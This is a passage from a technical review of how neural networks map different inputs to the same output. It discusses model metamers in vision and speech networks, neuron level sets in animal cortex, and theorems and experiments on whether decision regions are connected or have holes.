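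They took X-rays that both classifiers had labelled correctly, sampled images with the same five logits under one classifier, and gave the samples to the other, which often changed its answer. They then looked for cases where the original X-ray showed no enlarged heart but the other classifier labelled a sample as having one. The samples flagged by ConvNeXt, the better classifier, showed some critical changes that had left BiomedCLIP's logits nearly the same, while those flagged by BiomedCLIP mostly showed no clear change.

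Some disagreement was inevitable because Rousselot and colleagues chose X-rays that both classifiers had labelled correctly, so agreement started at 100 per cent and could only fall. Five logits also constrain very little in an image of 384 by 384 pixels, and the fibre loss for BiomedCLIP varied widely, with a mean of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 9.9. But two further results make the finding more convincing. Across the whole test set, the two classifiers agreed much better on real X-rays than on the samples. And when they repeated the experiment with two identically trained ConvNeXts, each model's predictions mostly stayed the same on the other's samples. If the samples were simply too strange for any classifier to label reliably, the ConvNeXts should have disagreed too.

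The method therefore finds images on which at least one classifier must be wrong, without needing new labels. It can't determine which one is wrong. ConvNeXt's higher AUROC is a reason to trust it more, but a radiologist would have to confirm that the hearts in the samples are enlarged.

### The reversed heart

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 vision-language models on rare anatomy, including situs inversus, a mirror-image arrangement of the internal organs found in about one person in 10,000. The questions were simple, such as which side the heart points to or how many fingers a hand has. The models averaged 71 per cent accuracy on typical anatomy and 28 per cent on rare variants, while three medical students averaged 83 per cent on the variants. The smallest Qwen3-VL model, with two billion parameters, dropped from 71 to 25 per cent. Most models'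 wrong answers usually described typical anatomy.

Such an error can arise in the image encoder, which may lose the position of the heart, or in the language model, which may receive the position but still give the usual answer. To find out which, Rousselot and colleagues sampled images that produce the same activations in the Qwen-2B encoder as an X-ray of a reversed heart. The samples they show have the heart on the usual side. They conclude that the encoder records the heart's position weakly or not at all, which would explain why Mayer and colleagues could not close the gap by mentioning rare conditions in the prompt.

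The rarity of the condition complicates this conclusion, because the diffusion model learned from X-rays in which nearly every heart is on the left. Suppose that the activations, within the sampler's tolerance, fit a reversed heart 100 times better than a normal one. The odds of a reversed heart are then

100 × 1/9,999 ≈ 1/100,

so a perfect sampler would still draw a normal heart about 99 times out of 100. For even odds, the activations would have to favour the reversed heart by a factor of roughly 10,000. Normal hearts in the samples are thus compatible with an encoder that records the side of the heart fairly well.

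This objection would not hold if the samples matched the activations exactly, because an encoder that gives identical activations for both sides does not encode the side, however rare the condition is. But the samples had a fibre loss of about 5.5, against 17.8 for the nearest real X-ray. Rousselot and colleagues point out that samples for ordinary X-rays have about the same loss, so the reversed heart did not make the target harder to match. They do not report how much of the loss a change of side would cause, which could be measured by comparing the activations of an X-ray and its mirror image. If the loss between the two were well below 5.5, the side would have little effect on the activations. If it were much larger, something else in the samples would have to explain their match, perhaps fine pixel patterns like those in the coloured digits.

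The figure's caption also describes the images as "selected samples". A single normal-looking X-ray with matching activations is enough to show that the encoder can confuse the two arrangements, even if that image was selected. But selected samples cannot be used to estimate how often reversed hearts appeared among the other samples, and that frequency would help to distinguish weak encoding from none.

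When Mayer and colleagues reversed the expectation set up by the prompt's wording, the gap reversed too, and models did better on rare anatomy than on typical anatomy. This shows how strongly the answers follow expectations. The result is equally consistent with an encoder that has lost the relevant detail, leaving the language model only expectations to rely on, and with a language model that overrides a good encoder.

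*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) provides some indirect support for the encoder explanation. It compares how much image encoders' outputs change when an image is rotated. DINOv2's output changed most, while that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a larger model from an earlier Qwen generation, stayed relatively similar. But the measurement averages the encoder's output over all parts of the image. The language model receives a separate vector for each part, so the averaging may have removed information about position that the language model could have used.

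## Comparing network invariances with human and animal perception

An image encoder that ignores which side of the chest the heart is on makes a mistake only because doctors care about the difference. To judge whether a network ignores the right things, we need to know what people and animals ignore. Vision researchers study this with metamers, in the original sense of different stimuli that look the same.

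The classic metamers are lights that look the same colour but have different spectra. The eye has three types of colour sensor, called cones, and each type's response is roughly a weighted sum of the light's power at different wavelengths. Two lights that produce the same three sums look alike. Suppose, with simplified weights, that the first type responds to green and yellow light with M = 2g + y, the second responds to green, yellow and red with L = g + 2y + r, and the third responds only to blue. Pure yellow light of strength 2 gives M = 2 and L = 4. A mixture of green at strength 1 and red at strength 3 gives the same values, so it looks yellow too.

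A spectrum measured at n wavelengths is a list of n numbers, and the cones fix only three combinations of them, leaving n − 3 null directions. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) recount in *MAME* that matches between physically different lights led researchers to discover that human colour vision relies on three types of sensor.

### Metamers made from noise

Researchers cannot read out the later stages of human vision in the same detail, but they can read out every layer of a network. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks and then showed them to people. To make a metamer for a given photograph and layer, they followed four steps:

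1. Run the photograph through the network and record the layer's activations, A.
2. Start a new image from faint random noise around mid-grey.
3. Compute the new image's activations, A′, and the mismatch ‖A − A′‖/‖A‖.
4. Change the pixels slightly by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, then return to step 3.

Feather and colleagues optimized each metamer for 24,000 rounds, halving the largest permitted step every 3,000 rounds. The initial noise leaves many ReLU units inactive, and inactive units have zero gradient. So when the researchers matched activations just after a ReLU, they computed the gradient as if that layer's slope were 1 everywhere.

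The metamers match the original's activations only approximately, unlike the exact logit metamers of invertible networks. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original and its activations resembled the original's more closely than would be expected from a million random pairs of training examples. Correlations between the two sets of activations were typically close to 1.

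The test required people to put the metamer in the same class as the photograph. They did not have to find the two images indistinguishable, because a person can notice many differences that don't matter for recognising an object, and most of the networks had learned only to recognise objects. A network with human invariances for object recognition should pass this test at every layer.

### How recognition fell with depth

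The image experiments used 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday classes such as bear, bicycle and oven. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 300, and clicked one of 16 icons. Guessing would succeed 6.25 per cent of the time. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could identify a metamer by remembering the original. The experiments ran online with about 20 participants each, after a short trial version screened out people who did badly. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people classified 89 per cent of natural photographs correctly.

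Feather and colleagues first tested five networks trained on ImageNet, then five trained on larger datasets. For all ten networks, people recognised fewer metamers from deeper layers, and they did little better than chance on those from the last layers. The networks still classified these metamers as accurately as the photographs. Many of the images looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no detectable pattern.

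Two speech-recognition networks gave the same result. Participants heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 words. Metamers from late layers sounded like noise, and recognition fell sharply.

At the last layers, metamers from four self-supervised networks were about as hard to recognise as those from networks trained with labels, so the labels do not explain why the metamers were unrecognisable. The preference for texture over shape does not explain it either, because two networks trained on restyled photographs, which make texture a less useful cue, had metamers just as unrecognisable as those of ordinary networks.

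Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise in every vision network tested, while training with random changes of the same size did not. People still recognised late-layer metamers less well than photographs. For the speech networks, the benefit was larger when the adversarial changes altered the network's internal representation of the sound's frequencies than when they altered the sound wave.

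Robustness itself does not seem to explain the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained vision networks, the correlation between robustness and the recognisability of last-layer metamers was only 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One avoided aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a network samples an image too coarsely, and the other imitated the first stage of the visual cortex. People recognised metamers from the first version much more often.

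These results seem to conflict with those of Balasubramanian and colleagues, who found that adversarial training made a ResNet-50 stay highly confident across more of the space between unlike images. But Level Set Traversal moves toward a chosen photograph of another class, while the metamer search doesn't aim for particular pixel values. The same network could therefore yield recognisable metamers and still stay confident along a path from an image of a goose to a near-copy of an image of a dog.

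### Invariances peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. The other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50 but did better with those from adversarially trained versions. Across 219 combinations of network and layer, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of the unwanted invariances are specific to a single network and not required by the task.

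Individual people might also have invariances that others don't share, in which case the networks would not be unusual. Nobody can test this directly, because making metamers for one person's visual system would require access to its internal responses. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and reduced aliasing made the networks' invariances less idiosyncratic, so a recognition system need not have so many idiosyncratic ones.

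If the unwanted invariances differ between networks, matching several networks at once should remove many of them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this by switching to a different network every ten steps of the optimisation. They used a set of four convolutional networks, a set of four vision transformers, and adversarially trained sets. They matched layers at 20, 50 and 80 per cent of each network's depth and evaluated the results on about 25 other networks.

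On average, these networks recognised 48 per cent of the early-layer metamers, 55 per cent of the middle-layer ones and 42 per cent of the late-layer ones. In most earlier experiments, the late-layer figure had been below 20 per cent. The improvement came mainly from the convolutional sets. Ordinary transformers gave poor results, and adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified.

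The improvement could also come from the larger number of constraints. An image that matches four networks lies in the intersection of four invariance sets, so it has to satisfy about four times as many equations, which should bring it closer to the original whether or not the networks' peculiarities differ. Matching a single network at a much wider layer would be a useful control. The low score for early layers is also odd, since these layers usually preserve the most information about an image. The search may have left noise that disrupted the other networks' responses. Lukas and colleagues describe the convolutional metamers as more human-like, but they did not test human participants.

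Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, asked whether networks of similar design share invariances. They took 80 networks from 15 families, such as VGG and ResNet, and used each network's features to predict brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. They built a separate model for each combination of network, person and visual area (V1 or hV4), giving 1,280 models. They then generated 9,000 metamers, each required to preserve the predictions of every model in one family, and tested each metamer on all 15 families.

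Their score is 0 if a metamer leaves a model's predictions unchanged and −1 if it changes them as much, in mean squared distance, as swapping one photograph for another. The average was −0.087 within the family that had produced the metamer and −0.413 across families, so metamers from one family changed the predictions of other families less, on average, than swapping photographs did. The pattern across families was stable when the researchers changed the target photographs, with a reliability of 0.977 out of 1.

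The advantage within families is weaker evidence of shared invariances than it looks, because the metamers were scored with the same networks they had been optimised for. Leaving one member of each family out of the optimisation would show whether related networks share invariances. The asymmetries between families are more informative. In one person's hV4, VGG's metamers preserved other families' predictions relatively well, but other families' metamers did not preserve VGG's. The reverse was true for MobileNet. This pattern would be expected if VGG's invariance sets were smaller and lay largely inside those of the other families, though Ono and colleagues caution that families of unequal size also constrain the search unequally.

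### What an unrecognisable metamer proves

The optimiser changes the noise only as much as needed to match the layer, so any noise that doesn't affect the layer remains. For example, in a linear model that computes k independent functions of d pixel values, gradient descent changes the starting image only within a k-dimensional space and leaves the other d − k dimensions unchanged. The search therefore finds unnatural members of the set even when the set also contains realistic photographs.

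Starting the search from noise is not enough to make a metamer unrecognisable. Suppose a model reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a thumbnail of 28 by 28 by averaging each block of 8 by 8 pixels, which keeps one 64th of the dimensions. Its metamer would be a coarse mosaic of the photograph with faint grain, and people could probably recognise many objects in it. If another model recorded the same number of random patterns instead, its metamer would also keep one 64th of the dimensions. But these would hold only about one 64th of the photograph's squared contrast, scattered across the image, and people would see noise. Both searches start from the same noise, so the difference must come from what the two models record.

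An unrecognisable metamer thus shows that the network responds in nearly the same way to an object and to an image in which people see no such object, however unusual the sampling that produced it. But it does not show how much of the set is unrecognisable, or whether the network confuses any images it would be given in use. Feather and colleagues accept that uneven sampling could affect comparisons between networks, if the search finds peculiar members more easily in some networks than in others.

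A recognisable metamer proves even less. The thumbnail model would do well on the test although it cannot classify anything, and Feather and colleagues note that a model that only copied its input would pass.

Feather and colleagues deliberately left out any preference for natural images, because it could add recognisable content that the network itself does not require. Samplers with a realistic prior have this bias. As a partial check, they added a penalty for rough, noisy images to the search on a standard AlexNet. People recognised more of the resulting metamers, but fewer than those generated from an adversarially trained network without the penalty. Smoothness is only a small part of what makes an image natural, so this doesn't show how people would judge realistic metamers. Ono and colleagues also list naturalistic metamers as untested.

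The choice of starting point matters even more when no person judges the result. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, made metamers for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, using five standard datasets. They began with random node features or random connections and matched the activations of a chosen layer. Their score combines the similarity S between the two graphs, scaled from 0 to 1, with the share M of nodes that keep their predicted label:

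CS = S·M + (1 − S)(1 − M).

If the features have a similarity of 0.1 but every node keeps its label, the score is 0.1, which Xu and colleagues would count as excessive invariance. They report that the problem is extreme in several classic architectures and that changing the design and training only partly reduces it.

The score counts any large change in the features as one that should change the label. For features, S is the cosine similarity between two lists of numbers, which can differ greatly in ways unrelated to a node's class. The search also starts from random features, which partly explains the low similarity. At S = 0.5, the score is always 0.5, whatever the network does. The experiment shows that very different graphs can produce matching activations, as expected from the dimension formula, but it doesn't show that the invariances are wrong.

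### Searching outwards from a photograph

Kamao and colleagues used a method they first released in 2025, which starts from a photograph instead of noise. They changed the photograph along directions taken from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and used a person's answers to determine how far to go. To get these directions, they measured how strongly each pair of filters responded together at an early, a middle and a late layer. These measurements summarise an image's texture, and the researchers picked three main ways in which this summary varies across natural images.

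Eight participants looked at a fixed point while three images appeared in turn off to one side. The first two were the original and an altered version, in random order, and participants said which one the third repeated. The change became smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after one mistake. This procedure converges on the size of change at which the probability p of a correct answer satisfies p² = ½, or p ≈ 0.71. Each participant completed 25 trials in each of 54 conditions.

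People were least sensitive to changes in the early layer's features. When the images appeared 4 degrees from the fixed point, the thresholds were 50.7 for the early layer, 0.51 for the middle one and 0.17 for the late one, in units of the features' standard deviation across natural images. These units are hard to compare between layers, but differences in contrast and three other measures of the images put the layers in the same order.

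Kamao and colleagues conclude that the early layer is less well aligned with human vision than the later ones. This is compatible with Feather and colleagues' finding that early-layer metamers are easy to recognise, because the two experiments test for opposite errors. The early layer keeps so much detail that people can recognise any image that produces the same activations. It also separates many images that people cannot tell apart, so people are more invariant to those differences than the network is.

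### Level sets of single neurons

A layer's metamers are the images that give every unit in the layer the same activation as the original image, so they form the intersection of the units' level sets. In *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, Wang and Ponce (2022) studied such level sets one unit at a time, first in monkey visual cortex and then in a network.

They used an image generator controlled by 4,096 numbers. While they recorded from a site in the cortex (a single neuron or a small cluster), a search algorithm adjusted the generator's images until the firing rate stopped rising. They then laid a two-dimensional hemisphere through the space of generated images, with the resulting preferred image near its centre. They showed the monkey images from a regular grid on the hemisphere and fitted a smooth surface to the responses. A typical level set of such a surface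 consists of curves, which are easy to draw and count. Some are closed loops, and others end at the edge of the hemisphere.

To describe each map, Wang and Ponce took 21 evenly spaced levels from the lowest response to the highest and counted the loops and lines at each. By a result from Morse theory, the number of pieces can change only where the level passes a critical value, such as the height of a peak or a saddle, or where a curve meets the edge of the map. The function

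f(x, y) = 1 − (x² − 1)² − y²

shows how this works. It has two peaks of height 1, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with a saddle of height 0 between them. Below 0, the level set is one loop around both peaks. At 0 it is a figure of eight, and between 0 and 1 it is two separate loops. At 1 the loops have shrunk to two points, and above 1 nothing is left. Someone who saw only the counts could infer that there are two peaks and how high the saddle is.

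Wang and Ponce made 90 maps from three areas: V1 (the first cortical stage of vision), V4 and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (pIT). For each map, they noted how far below the peak the level set remained a single loop. In pIT, it usually stayed a single loop over a wide range of levels, which indicates an isolated peak. In V1, it more often broke into several pieces even at high levels. The lowest single-loop level correlated with the area's place in the hierarchy (−0.57), and units in successive layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend (−0.59). Each map covers only a two-dimensional slice, so pieces that are separate there may join elsewhere in the full space.

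One neuron in pIT responded most strongly to a round, reddish-pink object. At 80 per cent of its maximum response, the level set was a closed loop, along which the object's colour moved around the hue circle while its shape stayed roughly the same. The neuron also responded strongly to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast, which supports the idea that its response depends little on colour. But most level sets could not be described so simply. The loop itself is expected, because a loop of constant response surrounds almost any smooth, isolated peak. Changes that have a name, such as a change of hue or a rotation, may be a small fraction of those that leave a neuron's response the same.

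In the network, Wang and Ponce could search the generator's whole space instead of a slice. They looked for images that gave a unit a chosen activation and were as different as possible from its preferred image. They ran 792,000 searches on 360 units, some starting from the preferred image and others from a random one. The searches from random images ended further from the preferred image, by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6 in two middle layers and more in later ones. Wang and Ponce conclude that the level sets are generally not path-connected. This assumes that a search from the preferred image can reach every part of the connected piece of the level set it enters, but a gradient search may get stuck.

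Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, tested computed invariances on living neurons. They trained a network to predict the responses of neurons in mouse V1. For each neuron, they then generated 20 images from a superlevel set, making the images as different as possible while keeping the predicted response to each at 85 per cent of the maximum or higher. When the researchers showed these images to the same mice, the neurons reached 75 per cent of their response to the single best image.

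Many neurons needed a fixed pattern in one part of the image region they respond to, but were invariant to which section of a certain texture filled the other part. To see whether such images occur naturally, Ding and colleagues ran 41 million pieces of natural images through the predictive network. Only 0.006 per cent reached the 85 per cent level. These were less varied than the generated images but closely resembled them, so for these neurons, at least, optimisation had not produced images wholly unlike natural ones.

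An animal may still see differences that do not change one neuron's response. A simple classifier using the activity of many V1 neurons could tell which of two such images the mouse was viewing, with a median accuracy of 80 per cent against 50 per cent for guessing. Feather and colleagues suggest that brains may recognise objects without discarding other details, by representing an object's identity and its pose separately. If so, a network that discards pose could give the same answers as a person on ordinary photographs and still have quite different metamers.

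Matching a whole population of neurons is a stricter test than matching one. Cobos, Muhammad and colleagues (2022), in *It takes neurons to understand neurons*, searched for images whose predicted responses matched the activity recorded while a mouse viewed a photograph. When shown to mice, these images reproduced the photograph's neural activity more closely than images from other decoding methods did.

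## Connectedness and holes in the regions that share a label

Both the level set of a neuron's response and a decision region can consist of several separate pieces. If all the inputs that a network labels "goose" form one connected piece, any of them can change gradually into any other while keeping the label. Otherwise, the network gives the same label to several disconnected groups of inputs.

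A connected region can still have holes. An example is the ring of points in the plane whose distance from the origin is between 1 and 2. Any two points in the ring are joined by a path inside it, so the ring is path-connected. But a loop that runs once around the hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the ring, so the ring is not simply connected. A loop can shrink to a point within a region exactly when it is the edge of a continuous, possibly crumpled disc that lies inside the region. One can therefore look for holes by trying to fill loops with such discs.

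If a ball is removed from three-dimensional space, any loop in the remaining space can still be filled with a surface, because the surface can bulge around the ball. If an infinite straight line is removed instead, a loop that encircles the line can't be filled. Swaminathan and Akgün point out that removing a flat subspace of d − 2 dimensions has the same effect in any d-dimensional space, so the high dimension of images does not by itself rule out such holes.

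### When width forces a region to be connected

For some networks, the architecture alone settles whether the regions are connected. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that every decision region is connected under three conditions:

- no hidden layer is wider than the layer before it, starting from the input;
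- the weight matrix of every hidden layer has full rank;
- the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, is continuous and strictly increasing and takes every real value.

Leaky ReLU, max(t, αt) with α between 0 and 1, meets the third condition. The proof starts at the output and works backwards:

1. In the space of the last hidden layer, a class wins wherever its score exceeds each of the others. Each comparison is a linear inequality, so the winning points form a convex set, which is connected.
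2. Undo the activation function. Under the third condition it has a continuous inverse, and a continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set.
3. Undo the linear map Wx + b. Under the first two conditions, every point of the set comes from some x, and the other solutions differ from that x by vectors v with Wv = 0. The preimage is therefore a connected set plus a linear subspace, and such a sum is connected.
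4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier layer until the input is reached.

Step 3 fails when a layer is wider than the one before it. The values of Wx + b then fill only a lower-dimensional slice of the layer's space, and a connected set can meet that slice in two separate pieces, as a horseshoe meets a line drawn across both its arms.

A small network from the paper shows the failure. It has two inputs, a hidden layer with one unit, a hidden layer with two units, and two outputs, and its activation function is max(t, t/2). The single unit turns the sum x₁ + x₂ into a number h. The next two units apply the activation function to h and −h, and their outputs add up to |h|/2. The first class wins if this total exceeds 1, so it wins if

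x₁ + x₂ > 2 or x₁ + x₂ < −4.

(The paper prints "and" instead of "or", which would make the region empty.) The region consists of two half-planes separated by a strip of the other class. No layer is wider than the input, but the second hidden layer is wider than the first, which is enough for the theorem to fail.

The full-rank requirement is mild, since random matrices almost always meet it. The requirement that the activation function take every real value excludes more, including the sigmoid, which takes only values between 0 and 1. Nguyen and colleagues could drop this requirement for networks with a single hidden layer. The possible activations then fill a box, which is convex, so its intersection with the convex set from step 1 is also convex. In deeper networks, the set is no longer convex when it is intersected with the box, and they left this case open. *Topological properties of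 basins of attraction* (2020) gives an alternative proof of the theorem for deep networks, but still assumes an activation function that takes every real value.

Ordinary ReLU is constant for negative inputs and never outputs a negative value, so the theorem does not cover it. Nguyen and colleagues built a ReLU network with two units in every layer and full-rank weight matrices. The region for its first class has two disconnected pieces. The points (0, 0) and (0, 5) belong to that class, but the whole band between x₂ = 1 and x₂ = 4 belongs to the other class.

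### Does a narrow network cause adversarial examples?

Nguyen and colleagues see a danger in networks that can only produce connected regions. If a true class is disconnected, such a network must join the class's separate parts with a path of inputs that all get the same label, and an attacker might find misclassified images along that path.

They illustrated this with one handwritten 1 from MNIST. Copies rotated by up to 5 degrees formed the red class, and copies rotated by 15 to 20 degrees in either direction formed the blue class. A leaky ReLU network with one hidden layer of 784 units, as many as there are pixels, learned all the training images. The theorem implies that its blue region is connected. They then took a nearly upright digit, altered it slightly so that the network called it blue, and drew straight lines from it to a left-leaning and a right-leaning digit. They checked 10,000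 steps on each line, and the network labelled the images blue with high confidence.

They recommend at least one layer wider than the input, so that the network can form disconnected regions. In a test with two inputs, two hidden units gave a nearly straight boundary, while three were enough to produce a disconnected region. But the theorem doesn't determine where the connecting path runs. In 784 dimensions, it could pass far around the upright digits, through unrecognizable inputs. A wide layer also doesn't prevent adversarial examples, which are easy to find in networks much wider than their input.

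### Regions without islands

Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, proved a related theorem that covers ReLU as well as any continuous, strictly monotonic activation function. If no layer, including the output, is wider than the input, every connected piece of every decision region is unbounded. Such a network can still divide a region into several pieces, as in the ReLU example with (0, 0) and (0, 5).

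The reason is geometric. In the plane, it takes at least three straight lines to enclose a point, as in a triangle. In d dimensions, it takes at least d + 1 flat boundaries, and a narrow network never has enough of them. So no such network can stay within 0.5 of a function that is −1 at the centre of a cube and 1 everywhere on its surface. To do so, the network would have to be negative at the centre and positive on the surface, which would give its negative region a bounded piece.

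Both theorems concern the space of all real inputs, but pixel values stay within a fixed range. Beise and colleagues give an example of a region that is disconnected inside a square of permitted inputs. A region that is connected in the full space can also become disconnected when inputs are restricted to the permitted range, because every path between two of its parts may pass through pixel values outside that range.

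Neither theorem applies to ResNet-50, because its first layer is more than five times as wide as its input and the network uses ordinary ReLU. The layer applies 64 filters at 112 by 112 positions, which gives 802,816 outputs for 150,528 inputs. The network's regions might be connected or might consist of thousands of separate pieces, and only experiments can help decide which.

### An upper bound on pieces and holes

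Architecture still limits how complicated a region can be. The Betti numbers of a set count its topological features by dimension: b₀ is the number of connected pieces, b₁ the number of independent loops that cannot be filled, b₂ the number of enclosed cavities, and so on. The ring has b₀ = 1 and b₁ = 1, so its total Betti number, the sum of these counts, is 2, while a solid disc has a total of 1.

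Gharesifard (2026), in *On the Topology of Neural Network Superlevel Sets*, bounds this total for the superlevel set of a network's output. Suppose that the network has d inputs and L hidden layers with N units in all. The total Betti number is then at most

2^(R(R−1)/2) · C · (d + min(d, R)(1 + 2L))^(d+R), where R = (r + 2)N.

The constant C depends on the domain in which one looks at the set, and the paper gives no value for it. The number r depends on the activation function σ. The function, or its r-th derivative, must satisfy an equation of the form

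ζ′ = a₀ + a₁ζ + a₂ζ², with a₂ ≠ 0.

The hyperbolic tangent satisfies ζ′ = 1 − ζ², so r = 0 for tanh. Softplus, log(1 + e^t), is a smooth version of ReLU whose derivative satisfies such an equation, so r = 1 for softplus. ReLU itself is not smooth enough to qualify, but functions of this kind can approximate it.

The equation lets one write every derivative of the network as a polynomial in quantities the network has already computed. Functions built this way are called Pfaffian, and they behave somewhat like polynomials. A polynomial of degree n in one variable has at most n roots, whatever its coefficients, and a Pfaffian function has a similar limit that depends only on the number of steps used to build it.

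The ReLU network from Huchette and colleagues that folds an interval onto itself shows how loose the bound is. With ten layers of four units, the inputs with an output of at least one half form about half a million separate intervals. A softplus network of the same size with large enough weights can approximate it closely enough to produce as many intervals. The bound for that softplus network, with R = 120, is about 10²³¹² times C.

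Part of the gap is unavoidable because the bound has to hold for every choice of weights, including contrived ones like the folding network. Gharesifard notes that it therefore doesn't describe the typical behaviour of a trained network. The proof also applies a general theorem about Pfaffian functions using only the numbers of units, layers and inputs. The bound guarantees that the number of pieces is finite for a given architecture, but it gives no reason to expect either one piece or a million in a real classifier.

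### Gluing inputs together

We can describe a network's topology by the holes in its regions or by what it does to the holes in its data. In *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, Beshkov (2025) takes the second approach and treats a network as gluing together all data points that have the same output. The part of each invariance set that lies in the data becomes a single point. Gluing the two ends of a line segment makes a loop, so a network can create holes as well as remove them.

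A ReLU network can map different inputs to the same output in two ways. It can flatten a whole linear region into fewer dimensions, or it can map parts of two different linear regions to the same outputs. For example, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1 maps the entire lower-left quadrant to −1, and it maps (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which lie in different quadrants, to 1. Beshkov proves that if the data in each linear region form a convex set, the overlaps between the regions' outputs are enough to determine the holes in the output. A linear program can find these overlaps by taking a point in one region and searching another region for a point with the same output.

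On artificial datasets such as nine pairs of linked rings, this method showed holes disappearing gradually from layer to layer. Earlier estimates showed a rapid loss in the first layers, but they relied on distances between points, and a network can squeeze a hole until it looks closed without gluing any points together. In a test with concentric spheres, training increased the number of overlapping regions, significantly for two- and three-dimensional spheres, but reduced their volume.

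The method suits only small networks, because the number of possible linear regions doubles with each added unit. Beshkov therefore examined only the regions that contained data points, and could miss gluing that involves other regions. The search can also find spurious matches at points that lie inside a populated region but away from the data.

The later paper *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2026) studies how many units a network needs to give its output chosen Betti numbers. By its formula, one input, five hidden units and two outputs are enough to make the output a loop. These results concern the shape of the output, so they don't determine whether the inputs that share a label form a single connected region.

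### Joining images by paths

For large classifiers, researchers have tested connectedness by building paths. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, used a simple recursive method to join two images with the same predicted label:

1. Take the midpoint of the two images, which is their equal blend. If the network gives it a different label, make the smallest change that restores the right one.
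2. Check the labels at sample points along the two straight segments from the midpoint to the ends.
3. If any label is wrong, apply the whole procedure to each segment separately.

In the ring example, the midpoint of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) is the origin, which lies in the hole. If each correction moves a point to a distance of 1.2 from the origin, the first might move this midpoint to (0, 1.2). The segment from (1.5, 0) to (0, 1.2) still cuts through the hole, so the method also corrects that segment's midpoint, to about (0.94, 0.75). After the same correction on the left, the path has four segments and stays in the ring.

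Fawzi and colleagues applied the method to CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, using 1,000 pairs of images of each of three kinds. The first kind paired two photographs with the same predicted label. In the second, one photograph originally had a different label, and a slight adversarial change gave it the same label as the other. In the third, one image was random noise, altered to get the same label as the photograph. The method found a path for every pair. Swaminathan and Akgün describe the 2018 conference version of this work as showing that such paths often exist in several classifiers.

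The regions were connected but not convex. A linear blend of two photographs with the same label kept that label about 80 per cent of the time, while blends of five or more usually did not.

If more than 0.3 per cent of the pairs of one kind had no path, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row would have been less than 5 per cent. But this holds only for pairs drawn in the same way. The sample would miss any isolated part of a region that contains no photograph and that neither adversarial changes nor altered noise happen to reach. A failed search would not have proved that a region is disconnected, because the path might need a detour that the method doesn't find.

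### Filling loops

Two paths between the same two points form a loop. In the ring, the first correction could equally well have moved the origin to (0, −1.2), and the path would then have gone underneath the hole. No one can deform the upper path into the lower one without leaving the ring. Swaminathan and Akgün looked for obstacles of this kind in image classifiers by trying to fill loops with surfaces:

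1. Take four images a, b, c and d with the same predicted label, and join them in a cycle with four paths built by the method of Fawzi and colleagues. This loop stays fixed from here on.
2. Stretch a first patch across it. Each point of the patch is a blend of the four images, (1 − u)(1 − v)a + u(1 − v)b + uvc + (1 − u)vd, with u and v between 0 and 1.
3. Check the labels on a grid of points in the patch. If all are right, accept the patch.
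4. Otherwise, split it into four smaller patches by adding a point in the middle of each side and one in the centre. New points on the loop come from its fixed paths, and the others start as averages of the corners around them.
5. Repair each new interior point that has the wrong label. Up to 50 gradient steps move it towards the right label, and a bisection then moves it back as close to the boundary as possible on the correct side.
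6. Repeat from step 3 for each smaller patch.

The original four paths are generally not straight, so the first patch only approximates the loop, and later splits bring the surface's edge closer to it. Once no two corners of a patch are more than half a grey level apart, the procedure accepts the patch if the network gives every corner the right label. This distance is a root-mean-square average over pixel values, where 1 means changing every value by one of its 255 steps. If any patch is still too large or has a wrong label after the maximum of 14 rounds of splitting, the loop counts as unresolved.

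The researchers used six ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-50 and the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, and built one loop for each of the 1,000 labels in each classifier. The procedure filled all 6,000 loops, none with more than ten rounds of splitting. The surfaces averaged 4,462 patches for Swin-T and 24,248 for DenseNet-121, an older convolutional network. These averages depend on the choice of images as well as the network. In ConvNeXt-Tiny and Swin-T, joining the same four images in a different order changed whether the first patch was acceptable for about a fifth of the classes.

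A comparison on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, included networks with random weights. An untrained network gave all 10,000 test images the same label, so there was only one region to test. To get more regions, the researchers subtracted each logit's average over the test images from that logit, and built loops in the regions of this adjusted classifier.

| Network | Loops | Filled | Median number of patches | Right labels in the first patch |
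|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, first run | 1,000 | 1,000 | 7,960 | 84% |
| Trained, second run | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8,482 | 81% |
| Adjusted random, first run | 770 | 394 | 64,564 | 6% |
| Adjusted random, second run | 750 | 483 | 60,690 | 7% |

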